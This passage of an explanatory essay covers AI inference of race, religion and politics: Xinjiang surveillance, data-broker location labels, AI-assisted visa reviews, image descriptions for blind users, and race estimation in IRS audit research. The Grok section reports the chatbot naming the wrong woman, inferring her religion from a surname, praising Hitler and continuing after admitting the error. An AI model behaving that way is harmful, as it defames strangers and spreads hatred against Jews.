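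This was an influence operation and did not involve inferring anyone's ethnicity. The state has even less need of an American chatbot to infer ethnicity. Its vendors had a working "Uyghur alarm" by January 2018, and much of IJOP seems to have needed only a list of rules. DeepSeek and GLM, two of the open-weight models that did nearly as well as GPT-4o in Dasanaike's tests on names, are Chinese, and a police force can run them without anyone's permission.

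The February case also shows that refusing a user's requests can make it harder to investigate what the user is doing. ChatGPT was still editing the user's reports, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. If ChatGPT had refused everything from the start, it would have helped the police less, but OpenAI would have known less about what they were doing.

Refusal still has some value. Several of these users apparently used a VPN to reach ChatGPT, so they presumably thought it did something better than the models they could use openly. Withholding that help makes their work slower or worse. It also keeps the developer from contributing to persecution, which matters morally even if the police find another supplier. Refusal probably has a larger practical effect in countries that have no AI industry of their own and whose police lack the staff to run open-weight models, although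 Dahua and Hikvision operate in most of the world and could sell them finished systems.

Help with paperwork may be more useful to such a state than help with recognising faces. The official who described IJOP's endless checks said tired officers had stopped doing them properly, and some villagers escaped further investigation as a result. A language model could read every record, write every follow-up question and flag when a villager's story did not match the data. OpenAI has not reported anyone asking ChatGPT to do this. If the police automate those checks, they will probably run a model on their own computers, where no developer can see the requests or ban the user.

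## Singling out protesters, worshippers and visa holders in the United States

Police in Xinjiang built their own system for recording what people do, while in the United States private companies collect similar records through mobile advertising and sell them to customers that include government agencies. Immigration officials have also examined foreign students' protest activity and writings for signs of support for terrorism. These records show where people went or what they wrote, but anyone using them has to guess what those people believe.

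### From a phone's location to a label

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, accused two data brokers, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, of unfairly selling people's locations and labels based on those locations. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* describes how locations are used to label people.

When an app has space for an advertisement, it sends a "bid request" to an exchange, where advertisers compete for the space. The request contains the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. It also contains the phone's precise location if the owner has location sharing turned on. Every bidder can see the identifier and any location included, even if they lose the auction. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla kept the data from auctions it had lost, which the exchanges' terms did not allow,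 and collected more than two billion identifiers between 2018 and 2020.

The broker then draws a virtual boundary, called a geofence, around a place and looks for devices that were inside it at a certain time. Mobilewalla kept its data indefinitely and advertised that it could tell whether someone had been to a political rally in the past five years. A phone's evening location is usually its owner's home, and some brokers match identifiers to names. One group used location data to identify a Catholic priest who had visited gay venues, and he had to resign.

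Brokers sell the resulting lists of devices as "audience segments". Gravy offered more than 1,100 of these, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc*. The last column of the table gives examples of people each method would probably mislabel.

| Label | What the broker recorded | Who else could be on the list |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely Republican Voter" (Gravy) | Visits to Republican events and conservative venues | Reporters, caterers, hecklers |
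| Churchgoer (Gravy) | Visits to particular churches, with dates and frequency | Organists, people using a food bank |
| Protester (Mobilewalla) | Presence near a protest | Police officers, local residents |
| Protester's race (Mobilewalla) | Places of worship the device had visited before | Wedding guests, members of mixed congregations |

The racial labels come from Mobilewalla's June 2020 report on people protesting a police officer's killing of George Floyd, a Black man. An employee explained the method in an internal email: "African-American churches indicate you are likely black etc." The report gave only group figures, but producing them required data on each individual, as with BISG.

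More precise data would not correct most of these errors. Gravy's location signals were accurate to about a metre, which might separate reporters in a press area from the crowd, but would not identify hecklers standing among supporters. Repeated visits are better evidence, since someone who spends forty Sundays a year in the same church is probably a worshipper, though they could be there to work. A rally usually happens only once, so a broker cannot use repeated visits to check whether an attendee was a supporter.

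### What the FTC's orders forbid

Both companies settled. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Mobilewalla from selling or using location data linked to sensitive places, including religious organisations, union offices and political protests. The order also bars the company from keeping data from advertising auctions for other purposes, and from selling data that could reveal where someone lives. Mobilewalla neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

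The FTC (2025) also finalised an order against Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel, which sells location data to government customers. The proposed order made an exception for limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement (FTC, 2024). Gravy therefore can't sell an advertiser a list of the phones at a mosque, but a government agency may still be able to get one. The orders became final in January 2025 and apply only to the companies they name, so other brokers can continue unless the FTC or a state acts against them.

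The complaint against Gravy treats selling sensitive inferences as a separate violation from selling the locations. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson objected in a partial dissent, reprinted in the Federal Register (2024), arguing that the law gives the FTC no basis for deciding which traits are sensitive. Ferguson also called the FTC's list arbitrary because it included protest attendance but left out gun ownership. Attending a protest, Ferguson wrote, "is a public act". Ferguson would instead treat inferences like the data behind them and require consent for both.

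That last proposal is close to Nissenbaum's view that the norms governing a fact still apply when someone infers it. But her theory counts against the argument about public acts, because people who let other marchers see them don't expect a company to look up their attendance five years later and attach it to their home address. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, which made further cases based on inferences alone less likely.

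### "Catch and Revoke"

On 28 February 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American embassies and consulates a cable titled "Catch and Revoke". He told officials to use law enforcement systems to monitor visa holders, including those already in the United States, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. From March, journalists used the same name for an AI-assisted review of student visa holders' social media accounts. The review was supposed to find supporters of Hamas, the Palestinian group that led the October 2023 attack on Israel and that the United States classes as a terrorist organisation.

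Much firmer evidence about the student cases comes from *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors and other academic groups. Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses and set out the facts in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025). He describes a process that relied on human analysts and a website.

Canary Mission is a website that lists more than 5,000 people whom it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. In March 2025 leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, who ran one of its intelligence offices, to review the names. Hatch took analysts from other units, including counterterrorism, because a small team would have needed about six months. The analysts looked for violence, obstruction and "support for terrorist organisations", a term nobody had defined for them. They wrote reports on fewer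 than 5% of the people they looked into. The department then referred some cases to the State Department, which could revoke a visa or find someone deportable.

Two of the reports concerned Yunseo Chung and Mahmoud Khalil, both permanent residents. The referral letters connected them with protests at Barnard College where people had handed out flyers written by Hamas. There was no evidence that Chung or Khalil had handed out any. Officers arrested Khalil on 8 March. Three days later, and less than a week after the letters, the White House press secretary told reporters that Khalil had distributed pro-Hamas flyers.

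Officials based their case against Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University, on a chain of associations. Öztürk had co-written an opinion article urging Tufts to sell its investments in companies with ties to Israel. She belonged to a student group that had backed the same proposals as another group, which Tufts later suspended over signs that showed weapons and called for "student intifada". The analysts could not find pictures of such signs, but the referral letter still said that Öztürk's associations might indicate support for a terrorist organisation.

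Stuart Wilson, a State Department official, reviewed the referral and wrote that it contained no evidence that Öztürk had engaged in antisemitic activity or made any public statement supporting terrorism. Wilson still recommended revoking the visa, and a senior colleague, John Armstrong, approved the revocation the same day. Four days later, plain-clothes officers arrested Öztürk in the street.

Wilson set out the evidence in the memo and stated plainly how weak it was, much as a good hedged answer would. This did not protect Öztürk, because the law let Armstrong revoke a student visa without proving support for terrorism. Careful caveats attached to an assistant's score likewise do not protect the person being scored if the reader needs only a reason to act.

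### Immigration law or punishment for speech

Rubio argued in March 2025 that "this is not about free speech". He said that nobody has a right to a visa, and that because the government would reject an applicant who announced support for Hamas and a plan to disrupt universities, it may also remove someone who does these things after arriving. Immigration law lets the secretary of state seek to deport people whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. The secretary can do so because of lawful speech only after personally deciding that a compelling interest is at stake.

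In some cases the government also had evidence of conduct. Chung faced charges of trespass and obstruction over a demonstration, and officials accused another student, Mohsen Mahdawi, of telling protesters to push supporters of Israel. Armstrong testified that mistakes in screening can lead to attacks like those of 11 September 2001.

The academic groups argued that the government was punishing protected speech and frightening others into silence. Young agreed, ruling that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens, and that criticising Israel does not amount to supporting Hamas. He found that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had set out to chill such speech. One witness, a professor at Brown University, had cancelled trips abroad, abandoned an article about Hamas and Israel, and stopped going to protests.

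In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. The order also gave members of the academic groups a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court has suspended that part. Both sides have finished their written arguments on appeal and are waiting for a hearing date, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, the case page of the Knight Institute, which represents the plaintiffs.

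In August 2026, a federal judge in California, Noel Wise, went further, holding in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026) that the legal provisions the government had used to cancel student visas and begin deportations were themselves unconstitutional. *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that noncitizens on the staff of Stanford University's student newspaper, one of the plaintiffs, had quit, refused assignments or asked the paper to take down their articles because they feared for their immigration status.

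Neither ruling settles how much the government uses AI, a question central to a separate lawsuit by three unions, including the United Auto Workers. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search noncitizens' posts for views it dislikes, and that union members have deleted accounts and stayed away from protests as a result. The case was still pending when the unions filed this version in May 2026.

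However, the government has been open about looking for certain views. The UAW cites an August 2025 announcement that immigration officials would consider "anti-Americanism" when deciding applications, and a presidential order against admitting people with "hostile attitudes" towards American culture or institutions. A model can score every account for hostile attitudes, but the score will depend on how the model, or whoever writes the prompt, interprets the phrase.

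### Exposure is not belief

People can attend a rally or repeat an opinion without agreeing with it. Some people go to rallies to report on them or argue with the speakers. Others quote a militant leader to condemn him, or share a video of an attack because a relative lives nearby. A program that treats all of this as support can be wrong about most people even if it reads every post correctly.

Suppose that 3,000 of 100,000 visa holders have posted about Hamas in the past year, and 150 of those 3,000 approve of it. A keyword search finds all 3,000 and no one else. If officials treat the results as a list of supporters, they will be wrong about 2,850 people, or 95% of the list.

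A language model should do much better than a keyword search because it can take into account what someone says about Hamas. It would still misread some posts, such as a video shared without comment or a joke that only friends would understand. Even people disagree about what some phrases mean. The letter about Mahdawi cited the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free", which some people hear as a call to destroy Israel and others as a demand for equal rights. GPT-4o chose the wrong party for about one in five Reddit users, even though it had only two options.

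Even a perfectly accurate model would not resolve the dispute between Rubio and the professors. It might correctly identify a student as sympathising with Hamas, but sympathy is different from giving money or other help, and Young held that even vile political opinions are protected. Accurate scores would make it easier to find the people whose speech the government wants to punish.

### Scoring a list of accounts

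An official conducting a review like Hatch's might upload a spreadsheet of account names and posts and ask an assistant to score each person's sympathy with Hamas from 0 to 10. A political scientist studying campus opinion might upload almost the same spreadsheet. The assistant could work through 5,000 accounts in far less than the six months Hatch expected a small team to need, which would remove one of the few practical limits on such a search.

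The clearest difference between research and targeting is usually the output the user requests. A researcher typically wants totals, such as the share of students at each university who express a view on the war, and can often delete the account names once the posts are coded. A user who asks for the fifty highest-scoring people, with their universities and immigration status, probably plans to do something about them.

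The source of the list also matters. Pollsters try to draw a representative sample. A list of every foreign student at a university, or of names from a website that accuses people of extremism, is a poor sample but would be useful to someone looking for targets. The rating categories can be another clue, because a study of opinion needs categories for people who oppose Hamas, have mixed views or express none, while someone looking for suspects may ask only about sympathy for Hamas. A request for a paragraph on each person explaining how their posts meet a legal ground for deportation is an even worse sign.

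All these signs can mislead. A researcher who follows the same people for several years needs to keep a record of who they are, and a journalist may have good reason to rank senators by what they post. An official can also replace the names with row numbers, have the assistant score the rows, and match the scores to the names afterwards.

An assistant could label the posts instead of the people, with separate categories for reporting, quoting, endorsing and opposing. That would suit most opinion research. The official could still add up the "endorsing" labels for each account, but students who had only reported on a rally would not be singled out unless the model misread their posts or the official ignored the labels.

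## Describing people to blind users and answering everyday questions

Police officers and immigration officials are presumably a small minority of the people who ask assistants about someone's background. Other users include blind people asking about a photograph and people curious about a surname, a politician or themselves. Refusing them usually prevents little harm, and it denies blind users information that sighted people can get by looking at the photograph.

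### What blind users wanted to know

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, who describe what the user's phone camera shows. In March 2023 the company began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, a feature in which GPT-4V, rather than a volunteer, describes the image. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until early August. By September there were 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day.

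Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves. Sighted people get this information by looking around or in a mirror. One tester called it "incredible" to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

Jonathan Mosen, who is blind and runs an employment agency, had early access to the app. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* describes how he asked about a picture whose caption mentioned only a happy blonde woman. He learned that she was taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and could then ask about her shoes. Later, the app stopped describing faces and showed a message that they had been obscured for privacy.

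OpenAI had several reasons. The model could recognise some public figures, and the company did not want ChatGPT to become a face-recognition tool. Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, warned that the model might give the wrong name to someone about to become famous. The company also worried that the model would comment on people's gender or emotional state.

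Most of these worries concern identification, but obscuring faces also prevented the app from describing them. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes stressed that its users wanted basic descriptions, not names. Without descriptions, they found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. Many users blamed Be My Eyes for the change, and David Redmond, writing at the time, described arguments in Facebook groups "at boiling point".

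A week after the company's statement, OpenAI announced that it was working on ways for the app to describe faces without naming anyone. It hoped to eventually let blind people identify others as sighted people do. On the same day, Be My AI began opening to all iPhone users, as Lane (2023) told other blind users in *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI*.

The Be My Eyes app now describes pictures that contain faces, but it does not identify people or give detailed information about them, according to the company's *Using Be My AI*. For users in Illinois, it does not describe faces at all. A blind woman in Chicago apparently can't use it to find out how her own face looks in a photo, even if she consents.

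Even when the app is free to describe someone, it may not give users what they need. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study that found Be My AI often gave long answers instead of the specific detail the user wanted. *Accessibility of Profile Pictures* (Mott, Tang and Cutrell, 2023) found that what sighted people would write about a profile picture also did not match what blind users preferred to know.

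### Skin tone or race, headscarf or religion

*It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on how to describe people. It reports interviews with 25 people who use a screen reader, software that reads text and image descriptions aloud. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, and 11 were transgender or non-binary, with three in both groups. The participants therefore relied on descriptions and belonged to groups that others often describe wrongly.

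Participants wanted to know more about other people's appearance than they usually found out. Nineteen thought this especially important when the conversation was about identity. Sophie, who is Indian, learned that a colleague was Black only when the colleague mentioned it while complaining that she earned much less than a man. Sophie thought they might have talked about such things earlier if she had known. Kai joined a large training group whose members introduced themselves with photographs. Members of a smaller group for people of colour saw her picture and invited her to join, but she had no way to look for them herself.

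Participants wanted describers to use a person's own words when they knew them. When they didn't, 24 of the 25 participants thought describing concrete details, such as skin tone, was more appropriate than assigning a race.

Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photograph of someone in a face mask walking down a street with a cane. If the describer knows how the person identifies, the description can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person". If not, it can begin "a person with darker skin". A description for friends may begin with just the name, Leila. Each version describes the mohawk, jacket and tennis shoes in the same way.

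This approach has drawbacks. Hoang, another participant, asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour. Some people of colour worried that "light" and "dark" encourage prejudice based on skin shade. Two participants thought careful wording withheld information, and that if a sighted describer has assumed someone's race, blind people should hear the assumption too. Others feared mentioning appearance in every description would give it more weight than a sighted person would.

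Participants disagreed more about whether AI should describe people. Six wanted companies to release such features despite the risk of bias, nine wanted them to wait, and ten doubted that AI was suitable at all. Bennett and colleagues advised against using AI to describe people's appearance and recommended software that helps humans write the descriptions.

The participants gave these opinions before GPT-4V was released. They knew an app that guessed age and gender, and it described one of them, Creo, sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Some of the doubters may have changed their minds as models improved. But 24 participants also wanted people to be able to opt out of AI analysis, and improving accuracy does not give people that option. It is also impractical for a blind user who photographs a bus queue to ask everyone in it for permission.

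The sample was small, and Bennett recruited it through leaders of activist groups, so the participants had probably thought about these questions more than most blind people. Still, almost all of them preferred concrete details, which an assistant can easily give.

Suppose the bus queue includes a woman in a headscarf. An assistant could describe her as "a woman with light brown skin, in a dark green headscarf that covers her hair and neck". This gives the blind user roughly the evidence a sighted passenger has. Calling her "an Arab woman" would be unfounded, since neither the scarf nor her skin shows where her family comes from. If the user then asks whether she is Muslim, the assistant could reasonably give a hedged answer, such as "Probably. Many Muslim women wear a scarf this way, but nothing else in the picture indicates her religion."

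The assistant should also be consistent about whose skin it describes. Some participants thought that listeners assume people are white unless told otherwise. Mentioning skin tone only when it is dark reinforces that assumption.

### Surnames, selfies, senators and colleagues

Sighted users also ask about ethnicity, religion and politics, often for harmless reasons. Someone who asks where the surname Steinberg comes from is asking about a word, and the assistant can answer fully: "It is German for 'stone mountain' and comes from places with that name. Many Ashkenazi Jewish families have it, and so do many families with no Jewish ancestry."

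The end of that answer matters because a surname can be typical of a group even when most people with the name don't belong to it, as with Lee among Florida's voters.

When a user says "Guess my ethnicity from my selfie," the guess is about a particular person, but that person asked for it and is the one most likely to mind if it is wrong. Blind people may have practical reasons to ask. Kai, for example, could not tell which emoji skin tone matched her own. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes how Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, uses Be My Eyes to assess her appearance.

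A good answer might be: "You have olive skin, dark wavy hair and brown eyes. Strangers might guess that your family comes from southern Europe, the Middle East or Latin America. A photo can't show whether any of those guesses is right, but your family history might." This tells the user how others may see them without claiming to know their ancestry. The assistant can't check that the selfie shows the user, so its answer should also do little harm if the picture is of somebody else.

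**"What would you say my politics are from our chats?"** The user has again consented, and chats are better evidence. GPT-4o could infer the party of about four in five Reddit users from their most revealing comments. The assistant should name the evidence so that the user can correct it: "I'd guess left of centre, but not confidently. You argued for rent control and higher taxes on wealth, but you also opposed stricter gun laws, and you may have been asking about some of this for work."

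The user may not have consented, since an employer or a border officer holding their unlocked phone could type the same question. An assistant usually can't detect this, but it can at least avoid saving its guess as a fact about the user. A saved guess would be available to anyone who later opened the account and might affect answers on other subjects.

**"What religion is this senator?"** If she has stated her religion publicly, the assistant can look it up and give the source so the user can check it: "She is a Methodist. She said so in an interview with her local newspaper, and her official biography mentions her church." She chose to tell the public, and voters may reasonably want to know. If she has never mentioned a religion, the assistant should say so and not guess from her surname, because holding office doesn't make everything about her public.

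**"Is my colleague Daniel Roth Jewish?"** Suppose Roth, an invented example, has made no public statement about his religion and doesn't know anyone is asking. The user may be planning a team dinner or trying to avoid holding a meeting on Yom Kippur, but may also be deciding whom to promote or looking for someone to harass. A good answer helps with the harmless purposes without guessing: "I don't know, and I can't tell from his name. If you're planning an event, you could ask everyone about food and dates to avoid."

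That suggestion also works better than a correct guess, because many Jews don't keep kosher and some of the other guests may not eat pork either. If the user replies that Roth has mentioned keeping kosher, the assistant can help find a caterer without inferring anything. If the user says the answer will affect a promotion, the assistant should decline and point out that religious discrimination at work is illegal in many countries.

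If an assistant declines to guess whether Daniel Roth is Jewish, the user can still ask about the origin of "Roth" and draw their own conclusion. Refusing all questions about surnames would fail genealogists and novelists for very little gain in privacy. But a user who asks about the surname would learn that many people called Roth are not Jewish, and would have no statement from an assistant about Daniel Roth to forward to others.

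### Grok and the surname "Steinberg"

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, treated a surname as proof after a user asked it an ordinary question. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reports that someone had posted a screenshot of a woman in a TikTok video and another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?"

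Grok named a woman as Cindy Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas. It added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." The phrase refers to an antisemitic meme that people post in response to Jewish surnames. CBS News reported that when users asked what it meant, Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. In another post, Grok asked whether the comments about the floods were "Peak Jewish" and answered, "Her name's Steinberg, so yeah".

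Almost everything in this chain was wrong. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to 2021, four years before the floods. Israel National News, citing NBC News, notes that the woman's name tag read "Nielsen". The comments came from a troll account, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Whoever ran that account could have picked any name, so "Steinberg" was not good evidence about the troll either.

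After Grok commented on the surname, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Asked why, it described rounding people up, taking away their rights and sending them to camps. When users pointed out that it had misidentified the woman, Grok admitted this several times but kept posting about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

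Steinberg is often a Jewish surname, as Grok said, and the harmless answer about the name's origin contains the same fact, so banning that fact would have been a poor remedy. The harm came from applying it to a stranger and then using her supposed behaviour as evidence against Jews in general. Grok added that the pattern did not hold "every time", but it gave no basis for claiming the pattern existed. Anyone who notices surnames only when they sound Jewish will seem to find such a pattern. The name tag read "Nielsen", and Grok would hardly have drawn a conclusion about people with that surname if it had read the tag.

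Reporters first looked for the cause in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its replies. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. It removed that instruction on 8 July, the day of the posts. Its later apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blamed an update from late on 7 July that had brought back some outdated instructions for 16 hours. After experiments, xAI singled out three of them:

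- to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. This explanation fits Grok's replies to neo-Nazi accounts better than its first post about Steinberg, because the user who prompted that post had asked only who the woman was.

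xAI deleted many of the posts, removed the outdated instructions, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also announced that it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. The incident still affected the next version, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt again, and Willison (2025) highlights a new line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on beliefs that earlier versions had stated.

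In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a test of six leading models that used more than 25,000 chats (ADL, 2026). Grok scored lowest at recognising and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* in Tom's Guide.

Blocking hate speech would stop praise of Hitler, but it would probably not stop a polite reply saying that the woman in the screenshot was Cindy Steinberg and likely Jewish. That reply would contain no slur or threat, but it would still have misidentified a stranger and guessed her religion without evidence, in front of people already angry about the floods.

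## Estimating race to find discrimination in tax audits, lending and housing

Grok guessed a stranger's religion from her surname and used the guess against her. Economists and regulators make similar guesses about millions of people's race to find out whether an institution treats one race worse than another. They have to guess because many institutions don't record race, which makes it hard to check whether their decisions fall harder on one group. An institution without these records may still look fair, because its files contain no information about race to discriminate by.

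### Estimating audit rates without knowing anyone's race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race or get it from other agencies. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. Legal and institutional constraints kept them from linking the returns to census answers about race.

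They instead used a version of BISG that adds first names, which identify Black Americans better than surnames do. They had a first name, surname and neighbourhood for 73% of returns, and used whichever of these they had for the rest. The average probability of being Black was 12.2%, matching the census, but only 4.4% of taxpayers had a probability of 90% or more. The researchers therefore had to estimate audit rates for two groups without being sure who belonged to either.

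An invented city shows how they did it. Eastside and Westside have 10,000 taxpayers each. Eastside is 80% Black and Westside is 20% Black.

| District | Audits of Black taxpayers | Audits of other taxpayers | All audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 288 of 8,000 (3.6%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) | 320 (3.2%) |
| Westside | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 80 of 8,000 (1.0%) | 140 (1.4%) |

Across the city, the agency audits 3.48% of Black taxpayers and 1.12% of others, a gap of 2.36 percentage points. A researcher who doesn't know anyone's race sees only the last column and the probabilities, 80% and 20%.

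One way to estimate the gap is to split each audit according to the probabilities, so that an Eastside audit counts as 0.8 of an audit of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of an audit of someone else. That gives 0.8 × 320 + 0.2 × 140 = 284 audits of Black taxpayers, or 2.84%, and 176 audits of others, or 1.76%. The estimated gap of 1.08 percentage points is too small because splitting audits this way treats everyone in a district as facing the same risk, whatever their race.

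Another way is to draw a straight line through the two districts and extend it from a probability of 0 to a probability of 1:

(3.2 − 1.4) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.0 points.

This is too large because Eastside taxpayers of every race face more audits than Westside taxpayers of the same race, and the line includes that difference in the effect of race.

The true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues proved that this is true whenever two conditions hold on average: Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability, and people with higher probabilities face more audits than others of the same race. They tested the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina's voter file, where most voters had stated their race, and found that both held. North Carolina may not represent the whole country, but six other states gave similar results.

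For the real returns, the method of splitting the audits gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line method gave a gap of 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The researchers got similar results for four other tax years, and when they estimated race from neighbourhood alone.

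### How a system that ignored race produced the gap

Much of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. The IRS audited 1.45% of people who claimed it and 0.31% of people who did not. Black taxpayers claim it more often, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap. Black claimants were also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, and this difference accounts for 70–73% of the gap in the main analysis. Other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%.

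The IRS uses software that does not take race as an input to select most EITC audits. To investigate, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which showed the errors people make whether or not the IRS suspects them. They then simulated several ways of choosing which claimants to audit, keeping the total number of audits the same.

| Returns the IRS would audit first | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
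|---|---|---|
| Its actual choices in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted underpayment of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual underpayment of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when audits aim to find all unpaid tax rather than just overclaimed credits. The claimants who owe the most are often business owners who hide enough income to seem eligible for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Black taxpayers make this error more often, probably in part because fewer of them are married and the rules generally stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child.

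The goal does not explain the whole gap. Even if the IRS had known in advance which credits were overclaimed, it would have audited fewer Black claimants than it did. The agency's predictions seem to have added to the disparity. For example, it used birth records to check whether claimants were related to the children they claimed, and for Black taxpayers those records more often lacked information about the father.

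The existing system was also cheaper. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Switching goals without reducing the number of audits would have raised costs almost tenfold, though the extra unpaid tax found would have more than covered the increase.

### What the IRS changed

In a September 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings, which its own research had confirmed. It promised to do far fewer audits by mail of claims for the EITC and similar credits. It had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

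The IRS then cut the number of EITC audits it began by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by its watchdog, TIGTA. That alone would roughly halve the percentage-point gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants, but the ratio between their rates would stay the same unless the IRS also changed whom it audited. The IRS was testing two new selection models to do this, and planned to check the results by estimating taxpayers' race with the method Elzayn and colleagues used. TIGTA criticised the IRS for setting no target for reducing the disparity.

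The improvement may not last. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) attributed the disparity partly to earlier budget cuts, because senior staff who handled complicated audits had left in greater numbers than those who handled EITC cases. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS has since lost thousands more auditors and other employees, and that its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) found that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. Its summary gives no audit rates by race, but many of the poorest taxpayers claim the EITC.

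The advisory committee wants the IRS to collect data on race, which would make estimates unnecessary. But in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*, Daniel Ho, one of Elzayn's co-authors, pointed out that response rates plummeted at some agencies that made the question voluntary. If the people who decline to answer differ from those who answer, the results could be less accurate than an estimate.

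Researchers also use such estimates to study who benefits from tax rules. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) applies them to the deduction for mortgage interest, which only homeowners can claim. In voting-rights lawsuits, plaintiffs who say that an election map weakens a minority's votes have typically had to show that racial groups vote differently. Ballots are secret and most states do not record voters' race, so expert witnesses have to estimate how each group voted.

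### Why researchers should keep the probabilities

Replacing each probability with a racial label makes a spreadsheet easier to use, but it can distort the estimated gap between groups. Under Chasalow and colleagues' formula, which covers two groups in a single place, labels shrink the gap. When audit rates also differ between places, labels can make the overall gap either too small or too large.

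If the researcher labels everyone in Eastside as Black and nobody in Westside as Black, the estimated gap in the invented city is 3.2 − 1.4 = 1.8 points, while the true gap is 2.36. This estimate is closer than the 1.08 points from splitting the audits, but only by luck, and the researcher cannot calculate the upper limit of 3.0 from the labels alone.

Now suppose the agency audits 3% of taxpayers in Eastside and 1% in Westside, regardless of race. It then audits 2.6% of Black taxpayers and 1.4% of others, a gap of 1.2 points. Splitting the audits by probability gives exactly that gap, while using the labels gives 2.0 points. Someone who has only the labels can't tell whether their estimate of the gap is too low or too high.

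### The dispute over car loans

US mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but car lenders may not ask for it, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. Car dealers often arrange loans and can add a markup to the lender's interest rate. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department ordered Ally, a large car lender, to pay borrowers $80 million over discriminatory markups, plus an $18 million penalty. The CFPB had used BISG to conclude that minority borrowers paid more. The order also required Ally to look for disparities across all its loans unless it stopped letting dealers set markups. Ally denied discriminating.

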